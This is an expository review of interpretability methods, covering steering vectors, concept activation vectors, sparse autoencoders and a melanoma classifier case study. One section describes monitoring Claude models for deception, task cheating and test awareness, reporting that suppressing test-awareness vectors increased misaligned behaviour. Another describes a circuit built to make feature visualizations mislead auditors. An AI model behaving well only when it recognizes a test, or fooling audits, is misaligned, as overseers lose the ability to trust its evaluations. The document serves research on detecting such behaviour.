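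Collecting more examples doesn't make a concept vector's effects consistent. With 200 to 500 examples, drawing a new sample gave almost the same vector (cosine similarity above 0.99), but the vector's effects still varied from question to question.

Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions. For instance, if two pairs have the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. Two pairs with the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it. Steering also worked better when the vector clearly separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. An analyst can measure both properties before steering to identify vectors that may be unreliable.

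Braun (2026) studies the same datasets at greater length in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and concludes that a single added vector is too simple to approximate many behaviours. This fits the correlations, but the experiments don't rule out other causes of unreliability, such as questions that measure a behaviour poorly.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failures on individual prompts into four types. The most common type made up 30 to 90 per cent of failures, depending on the task. In these failures, the prompt's activation pointed away from the steering vector. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt, but the model may encode it in a different direction. In another 10 to 27 per cent of failures, the model was so sensitive to small changes in its activations that steering had almost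 no useful effect.

Researchers can also make steering look more reliable by adjusting its strength for each test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore fixes the settings once, then tests whether steering works on clean inputs and under more difficult conditions, and whether it preserves the model's other abilities.

### From steering to explanation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering a model by adding a vector only identifies a way to change its behaviour. If adding a vector makes a model more honest, a researcher would need further evidence that the model itself uses the vector to represent honesty. This evidence could include the same effect on quite different inputs and no effect on unrelated behaviour.

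Braun and colleagues' results support this objection. They made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, which differed, for example, in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour. On the whole the vectors steered the model about equally well, but the cosine similarity between them was sometimes as low as 0.07. At most one of two nearly perpendicular vectors can be the direction the model uses, if it uses a single direction at all.

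A direct test of an explanation is whether it predicts what happens when someone changes the concept in the text. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for this, built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited the reviews to make the food, service, ambiance or noise good, bad or unmentioned while keeping everything else the same, which gave 15,089 texts in all. In one simplified example, a 4-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about the waiter. When an edit makes the lobster terrible, the overall rating falls to 2 stars.

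For a model f that predicts the rating, the true effect of an edit is

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review).

This applies the idea behind Goyal and colleagues' recoloured bars to single texts. With BERT, changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. Each explanation method predicted the effect of an edit without access to the edited review, and its error was the distance between the predicted and true effects.

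The most accurate method was a simple baseline that did not use the model's internals. It compared the model's output on the original review with its output on another real review that had the desired combination of qualities. TCAV and most of the other methods were less accurate. One method that removes a concept from the activations tied with the baseline on one of the three distance measures.

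The test puts TCAV at a disadvantage because the method gives the same sensitivity whether the food changes from bad to good or from bad to unmentioned, while the baseline is given the specific change to predict. TCAV's sensitivities are also not measured in stars. But the baseline did better even on the measure that ignores the size of the effect. A user who wants to know what would happen if the food were better will therefore learn more by finding a comparable review than by computing a CAV.

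### Benchmarks with known causes

Human edits are expensive and may change more than intended. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program to specify how the concepts influence each other and GPT-4o to write the texts. Its three datasets contain personal statements from job applicants, descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about their risk of violence at work.

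To change an applicant's gender, the program keeps all the random choices fixed, recalculates everything that gender influences, such as education, and has GPT-4o write the statement again. The effect of gender therefore includes its indirect consequences, whereas the edits in *CEBaB* change only one concept. An explanation could be right about one kind of effect and wrong about the other.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. Besides the error, they measured order-faithfulness, the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect on a class score. Random ordering should be right about half the time.

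| Method for explaining single predictions | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar text, using a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find a text with similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Remove the concept from the activations (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Finding a similar text was again the most accurate approach. Toker and colleagues report that asking a language model to edit the text was more accurate than this on *CEBaB*, but here it was no better than random ordering. They suggest that a language model imitates human editors well, which helps when human edits are the standard of comparison.

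The benchmark includes TCAV only as part of ConceptShap, a method that ranks concepts by their importance to a model as a whole. In both of the cases listed, ConceptShap identified just one of the three most important concepts. For one model that predicted violence against nurses, these were gender, department and age, but ConceptShap chose gender, race and seniority. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's texts and was also one of the models studied. But the benchmark gives exact reference effects for more complicated relations between concepts than the restaurant reviews contain.

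### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is trained from random starting values. If its features belong to the model, a second training run should produce them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs.

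Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the small language model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in 75 per cent of runs. This doesn't show that autoencoders have become more stable than in an earlier result, which came from a different model and much larger dictionaries.

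Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as punctuation or parts of words.

Different runs can also represent the same information with different features. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67, so every feature would count as missing from the other run. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that changed from run to run still lay in largely the same region of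 activation space. In that case the region may be a real part of the model, even though a label for any one feature in it depends on the training run.

As a remedy, they pooled the features of several runs and built a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. Its features are more repeatable, but their labels can still be wrong.

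### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by automatic interpretability scores. A language model describes a feature from its top-activating passages, and the score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained networks.

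One explanation for the result is that a random network still turns different words into different activations, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, and these features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the features are.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the part that determines which texts activate a feature was random. In a third, the directions could change, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

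| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is not fully random, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each feature turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting vector. Under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, each feature would still count as the same as that vector. The small differences in the table show that good scores on these measures can't establish that trained autoencoders have found the model's own concepts, but they don't prove that the autoencoders find nothing real.

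Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth 43 per cent, almost all of them common ones. Safety assessors are often looking for rare concepts, so an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may still lack the feature they need.

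In *AxBench*, a linear probe was also better than a sparse autoencoder feature at detecting a concept someone can already name. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed most of the gap, but an analyst with such examples could train the probe instead. The remaining advantage of a sparse autoencoder is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to test.

### Use in assessments of Claude models

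The AI company Anthropic has used these methods to assess its Claude models before release. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes sparse autoencoder features as one of several experimental tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Anthropic used them more widely in its assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview (*System Card*, 2026).

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and they used gradients to estimate which features influenced an output. *Section 4b* of the summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts during training and checked them for features related to deception, cheating on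 tasks and awareness of being tested.

Such monitoring is hard to rely on when the behaviour to be detected is rare. Suppose one transcript in 1,000 contains deception, and a feature is active in 95 per cent of those and in 5 per cent of the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the transcripts in which it is active would contain deception. The feature would still be useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but a count of its activations would be a poor measure of how often the model deceives.

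Anthropic has also used steering to find out whether its models behave well only because they recognize a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The researcher Tim Hua writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that evaluation-related features, including one labelled "AI safety", had become more active during that model's training, and that Anthropic steered along them.

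In *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, the blogger savvyoverthinking reports that suppressing such vectors in Opus 4.6 increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with human misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. The blogger says Anthropic released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards, and criticizes the decision.

Such an increase is a reason to trust the ordinary test results less, but it has more than one possible explanation. The model may behave better when it recognizes a test. The vectors may also contain something like general caution, because texts that resemble safety tests often involve harmful requests, and suppressing caution would make any model more compliant. Large changes to the activations can also damage a model's judgement in general.

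Suppressing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from such damage. To separate test recognition from caution, researchers could compute the vector from tests and real conversations that contain the same harmful requests, so that only the signs of a test differ.

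## Published advice and its trial on a skin cancer classifier

Several teams that found these faults have also published advice for users of the methods. Nicolson and colleagues tried their advice on a network that detects melanoma. At first, the TCAV scores suggested that the network judged skin lesions much as a dermatologist would. The recommended checks gave the team good reason to distrust those scores but did not produce better ones.

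### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploration but not for confirmation. On a conference poster about the same work, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues say the method is best used to generate hypotheses. For example, an analyst who sees wheels in a synthetic image might suspect that the unit detects cars, and then measure its activation on photographs of cars, bicycles and empty roads. These measurements will probably reveal the mistake if the suspicion is wrong, but an analyst who reports a car detector based on the image alone has no such check.

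They also advise analysts to always combine synthetic images with other methods, including samples from a dataset, as Olah and colleagues had advised earlier. If the synthetic image shows wheels but the natural exemplars show clocks, the analyst has reason to investigate. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement, partly because someone with access to the network can manipulate its exemplars too.

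Tampering is also the reason for their advice on audits. Other researchers had proposed feature visualization as an auditing tool, for instance for a regulator who examines a company's model. Geirhos and colleagues consider it unreliable for any auditor who did not train the model. To prove the point, they built a unit A that behaves like a feather detector on photographs but whose feature visualization shows a doughnut. It combines an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form,

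A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is larger than any activation. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so A equals D. Activation maximization starts from noise, which E recognizes as synthetic, and the image continues to look synthetic at every step, so the search heads for a doughnut from start to finish.

The added classifier was right 99.5 per cent of the time. When the team used this circuit to swap the visualizations of all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A different method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The team added a term to each unit that is zero at the activation levels photographs produce. In ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all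 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a start-up might want to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator in this way, but they don't know whether this could become realistic.

### Checks on a concept vector

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks, which follow from their experiments on drawn shapes and photographs:

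- Compute CAVs in several layers and see whether their scores agree.
- Compare the CAVs of related concepts. Opposites such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" should have a negative cosine similarity, or at least be less similar to each other than to other concepts. Even then, a high TCAV score may come from an entangled concept.
- Plot the spatial norms to see which parts of the image the CAV depends on, and compare them with where the concept should appear.

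Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also advise against judging a CAV by accuracy alone, since classifiers trained without any pictures of the concept were nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. They recommend using their measures of concept alignment as well. To compute the CAV, they recommend the difference of means when examples are scarce, a trained classifier when they are plentiful, and segmentation masks when the concept is an object with a clear outline.

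The two teams differ on how to choose layers. Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on layers near the output, partly because concept classifiers tend to be more accurate there. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn against choosing layers by classifier accuracy, because some late layers in their tests had accurate classifiers but poorly aligned CAVs. They propose choosing layers by alignment instead, but say that the relationship between alignment and depth needs more study.

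Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also encourage researchers to verify CAVs with feature visualization. In practice, this conflicts less with Geirhos and colleagues than it seems to. When Lysnæs-Larsen's team applied activation maximization to a CAV for "car", the image contained vegetation and stretches of road. This gave them reason to suspect the CAV, which they could follow up with other measurements. An image containing only cars would not have shown that the CAV was reliable. The team found concept localization maps even more useful for subtle faults. These maps highlight the parts of a photograph that contribute to the concept classifier's decision, and they showed that "building" CAVs relied on the upper corners.

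### Rules for spending a sample

The published advice on random examples is contradictory. To get a stable TCAV score, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs of modest size, whereas Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single CAV and their smooth score.

Schnoor and colleagues also advise against using the spread of sensitivities among a class's images to estimate the noise in the CAV. Images differ from each other for reasons that have nothing to do with which examples the analyst happened to draw. Their recommended score instead divides each image's sensitivity S(x) by τ(x), the standard deviation that this image's sensitivity would have between draws:

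score = average of Φ(κS(x)/τ(x)).

Here κ = 1 corresponds to α†, which gives a probability, and κ = 1/√(s − 1) corresponds to α\*, which matches the average over s runs. For the zebra image with a sensitivity of −0.05, τ was 0.06 in the earlier example, so the image contributes 0.20 when κ = 1. This correction removes a weakness of using a single noise level for the whole class, but it requires an estimate of how the CAV's components vary together.

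Neither rule helps if the CAV represents the wrong thing, which turned out to be the main problem with the melanoma classifier.

### The melanoma classifier and its concepts

Skin cancer classifiers are known to respond to irrelevant features of photographs. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a certified network that gave higher melanoma scores to lesions with surgical ink on the surrounding skin. The ink lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identified, from 84.1 to 45.8 per cent.

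Nicolson and colleagues based their example on a 2023 study, *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, which used CAVs in a single layer. Its dataset isn't public, so they built a similar classifier by training a ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesion photographs. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless lesion 91 per cent of the time. The 2023 study did not use TCAV, so the trial shows how to check a TCAV analysis but doesn't test that study's conclusions.

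The medical concepts came from derm7pt, a dataset in which experts have labelled features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels). The experts marked each feature as regular or typical, irregular or atypical, or absent, and the team based 12 concepts on these labels. The team also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers by hand as possible confounders, since a network might learn to rely on any of them if they were more common in pictures of melanomas. For each concept, the team used 70 images and computed 30 CAVs, changing the random negative examples each time.

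| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the CAVs | TCAV scores for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Random images | 50 to 65% | Mostly consistent across layers, high for irregular features |
| Medical | Images labelled "absent" | 60 to 75% | Much the same |
| Confounders | Random images | 80 to 90% | Often not significant |

### Convincing scores from poor vectors

With random negative examples, the medical CAVs were barely better than guessing, so the team switched to images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. This improved their accuracy, but it remained well below that of the confounder CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that dark corners and rulers are easier to recognize than irregular streaks. The 2023 study had also found lower accuracy for its medical concepts.

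The TCAV scores still looked good. Many medical concepts had similar scores in every layer tested, so they passed the consistency check. Irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the confounders often had no significant effect. From these scores alone, an analyst could have concluded that the network uses the features an expert would use and is unaffected by rulers.

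The scores are suspect because they barely changed when the team replaced the negative examples, even though one set of CAVs could hardly recognize the concepts. One possible explanation is that the concept examples contained more melanomas than the negative examples, because irregular features are more common in melanomas. A CAV computed from them would point partly towards melanoma in general, and moving the activations that way would raise the melanoma score whether or not the network uses streaks or blood vessels. The scores would also agree across layers, because every layer tested carries information about the diagnosis. The trial did not test this explanation. A test would need concept and negative examples with the same proportion of melanomas.

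*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causability from causal validity. Causability is how well an explanation gives a specialist a clinically meaningful understanding, while causal validity means that the feature named in the explanation influences the model's prediction. The high scores for irregular features were easy to believe because they matched medical knowledge, but this match is no evidence of causal validity.

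### Similar vectors for opposite concepts

After checking related concepts, Nicolson and colleagues changed their minds and concluded that the CAVs trained with "absent" images as negative examples did not represent the concepts they were named after. CAVs for opposite concepts were often more similar to each other than to any others. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones and zero or negative similarities with all the others. The team suspects that the CAVs for opposites were similar because both were contrasted with the same "absent" images, and the pattern did disappear with random negative examples.

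Another possible reason is that regular and irregular vascular structures both involve blood vessels, which the "absent" images lack. Suppose one neuron responds to the presence of blood vessels and another to their regularity. The mean activations might be (0, 0) for images without vessels, (2, 1) for regular vessels and (2, −1) for irregular ones. The two difference-of-means CAVs are then (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 even though their regularity components are exact opposites. In this example, each CAV correctly represents what distinguishes its set from the "absent" images.

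Even so, the analyst couldn't use these CAVs to find out whether irregularity matters. A class score that rises with the number of vessels and ignores their shape would be positively sensitive to both CAVs. Using regular vessels as the negative examples for irregular ones, as in Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs, would give (0, −2) and isolate the difference. Nicolson and colleagues were therefore right to distrust the label "irregular", but a positive similarity doesn't always mean that something went wrong in computing the CAV. The check would be more useful if the analyst first worked out what similarity to expect from the negative examples.

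The team rejected both sets of medical CAVs because it did not believe that either could give meaningful TCAV scores. The CAVs computed with random negative examples were too inaccurate, and those computed with "absent" images failed the comparison between opposites.

### Rulers and dark edges

The confounders gave better CAVs. In earlier layers, the spatial norms for dark corners were high in the corners, as expected. Those for the medical concepts were high in the middle, also as expected, because the photographs are centred on the lesion. The CAVs for dark borders, however, depended almost entirely on the top of the picture.

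This pointed to a bias in the probe set, so the team recomputed the CAVs after randomly flipping the images horizontally and vertically. Accuracy improved for all three confounders, and their TCAV scores became significant in more layers. The spatial norms for dark borders hardly changed, which surprised the team and suggests that the network itself represents dark borders unevenly.

The improved CAVs still did not settle whether the network relied on the confounders. The evidence that it used dark corners was weak, and results varied widely between CAVs. For rulers, the score was above the random average in one layer, which would suggest that a ruler makes a diagnosis of melanoma more likely, but below it in a later layer, which would suggest the opposite. The accuracy of the CAVs in the two layers differed by less than 1 percentage point, so it gave no reason to prefer either layer. Testing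 several layers revealed the contradiction, but the advice includes no rule for resolving it.

### A vector that could pass every check

The recommendations also contain few thresholds. In their experiments on drawn shapes and ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues used only CAVs with at least 90 per cent accuracy, but in the melanoma trial they considered the confounders' CAVs suitable at 80 to 90 per cent. They don't specify how much similarity between two opposites is too much, or how many layers must disagree before an analyst should discard a score. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues set no threshold for their alignment measures either, and none of the CAVs they trained was fully aligned with its concept.

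Two careful analysts could therefore run the same checks on the same network and disagree about whether to publish the scores. A fixed threshold might not help much, because the expected values depend on the concept, the layer and the negative examples. Baselines computed for each case would be easier to defend, such as the similarity between CAVs for unrelated features that use the same negative examples.

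A misleading CAV can still pass all of the checks. Suppose that in a probe set, irregular blood vessels always occur in red lesions and regular vessels in unusually pale ones, and that the network relies on redness. A CAV for "irregular vessels" might then represent only redness. It would be accurate, because redness separates the concept examples from the negative ones. Its similarity to the CAV for regular vessels would be negative. Its spatial norms would be high in the middle of the picture, and its TCAV scores could agree in every layer. Replacing the background would not affect it, because the redness is part of the lesion. The analyst would report that the network uses irregular vessels. Only examples of red lesions without irregular vessels, or of irregular vessels without redness, would reveal the mistake.

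To collect those examples, someone has to think of redness and label it. The experts who made derm7pt had labelled the medical features, but Nicolson and colleagues had to label the confounders themselves, and they knew from the 2023 study which ones to look for. The checks on related concepts work only for concepts that already have labels. Several of the alignment measures also need an outline of the concept in each image, so they work for objects such as horses and buildings but not for properties of the whole picture, such as colour balance.

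### Networks with a known target

Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV on skin lesion networks for which they knew the right answer. They trained 16 control networks, each to recognize a single medical feature, such as vascular structures or pigmentation. A sound concept test should rank that feature above the others. They built the training data from pairs of images that differed strongly in the chosen feature but were similar in six other features and had the same diagnosis, so that a network could not easily succeed by learning something else.

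TCAV passed if the right concept had the highest average score, and differed significantly from random CAVs, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 networks and none of the four vision transformers. This is much more encouraging than the melanoma trial, but the task was easier because each control network had one feature to learn, and the matching had separated it from the other six. In the data that melanoma classifiers learn from, the features occur together.

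The software also affected the results. With the default settings of Captum, a library of interpretability tools, TCAV failed on all three matched networks it was tried on, and 95.8 per cent of its scores for the classifiers in the study were exactly 0 or 1. An analyst who relies on default settings may therefore get much worse results than TCAV can give.

In an earlier version of the test, one network was meant to recognize a blue-whitish veil, a hazy area that can indicate melanoma. Only 41 of the 33,126 images had a score of at least 0.5 for this feature. As a result, the images labelled as high and low in veil differed more in their blood vessels (by 1.22 standard deviations) than in the veil itself (0.33). TCAV still ranked the veil first. Rahman and colleagues call this result circular, because the network's training data and the concept examples came from the same labels. Any confusion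 in those labels was present in both, so the ranking was not evidence that TCAV worked.

They also trained a network on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so it could learn nothing general about melanoma. The largest TCAV effect in this network was 83 per cent of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. The effect could be this large even though the network's outputs hardly varied between images, because TCAV does not account for the size of a sensitivity. The exact percentage means little because the comparison included only one shuffled network.

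Rahman and colleagues did not test Nicolson and colleagues' checks, but their results suggest two more, which they describe as practical. The first is to see whether the method recovers the target of a matched control network. The second is to compare the method's scores with those for networks trained on shuffled labels. These controls test the explanation against a known answer, which accuracy, similarity and spatial norms can't do. Both checks still require concept labels, and a method that works on the controls may fail on the real classifier.

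The same study also tested a more direct approach, using a diffusion model to change one feature of a skin image and recording how the network's output changed. This identified the right feature in all 16 matched networks, although the method had not detected the veil and so had failed a validity rule that the team set in advance. Changing one feature at a time was also hard. Increasing pigmentation raised a separate model's score for veil by 7.2 standard deviations and its score for pigmentation by only 3.2. Editing images avoids the problem of computing a CAV, but the edits need to be checked as carefully as the CAV.

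### What published studies check

Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed papers that use CAVs in computer vision and medical imaging, including work on skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue samples. Almost none had examined how layers, entanglement or position affected their results, and the few exceptions had only computed CAVs in several layers. Nicolson and colleagues name nine papers that could have benefited from their advice. All nine could have checked for entanglement, eight for dependence on position, and six for consistency across layers.

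Ramaswamy and colleagues and Pfau and colleagues, who each wrote one of the nine papers, were investigating weaknesses of concept-based explanations, so even researchers who know the risks may leave out some checks. The nine papers are examples, not a random sample, and a missing check doesn't prove that a conclusion was wrong.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues list eight papers that use classification accuracy to judge the quality of CAVs, including the one that introduced TCAV. They also observe that researchers often scrutinize directions found by automatic methods, because these have no names and have to be interpreted. Researchers rarely question a CAV computed from labelled examples. Its label seems to show what the vector means, but only describes what the analyst intended it to mean.

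These observations concern published research, and engineers or hospital staff who use the methods privately may have different habits. Innani and colleagues, who wrote recommendations for a group of pathology researchers in the medical imaging society MICCAI, describe TCAV as still mainly a research method. Their advice, which overlaps with that of Nicolson and colleagues, is to test several layers, validate on examples not used to compute the CAV, and include control concepts that should have no effect.

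They also cite a consensus of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology on AI systems that predict outcomes or treatment responses. The experts considered reliable reference labels, good performance and success on new data essential, but only recommended explainability. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, in which the need for an explanation depends on the risk of the task. A hospital that followed the consensus could adopt a system without any concept-based explanation if the evidence for its performance was strong enough. For a melanoma classifier, that may be safer than relying on the convincing but meaningless scores from the trial.

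*ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists inconsistent scores in adjacent layers and the influence of correlated concepts among the weaknesses of CAV-based methods. Testing more layers and comparing more CAVs helps analysts notice these problems, but separating the effects of correlated concepts requires different data or a different method.

### Exploration with a follow-up test

None of these teams wants researchers to abandon the methods. Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualizations useful for analysing what a network represents. Nicolson and colleagues say that the properties they studied are no reason to stop using CAVs and can be useful, as in their test of stripes on the left and on the right.

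The best argument for continuing to use these methods is that even an unreliable method can produce a valuable hypothesis, as long as there is a good way to test it. For example, an analyst could follow up the weak evidence about dark corners by painting black corners onto photographs that lack them and recording how much the melanoma score changes. The result would not depend on the CAV, the layer or the negative examples. The same approach works for rulers, which are easy to add to a picture. In the 2024 competition, contestants used synthetic images and text-based CAVs to guess the hidden triggers, and a guess such as "spoon" is easy to check by showing the network pictures that contain a spoon.

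The argument is weaker for irregular blood vessels, because they are harder to add to a photograph than a ruler, and generating an image with them may change several other features too. An analyst may have to collect matched photographs or ask dermatologists to judge the edited ones. A plausible hypothesis could remain untested for a long time, and readers may come to treat it as a finding.

Finding nothing in exploratory use also doesn't show that a network is safe. In the melanoma trial, the confounders' scores were often not significant until the team flipped the images. Before that step, the team might have reported that the network showed no sign of relying on rulers, which would have used an exploratory method to confirm that the network was safe.
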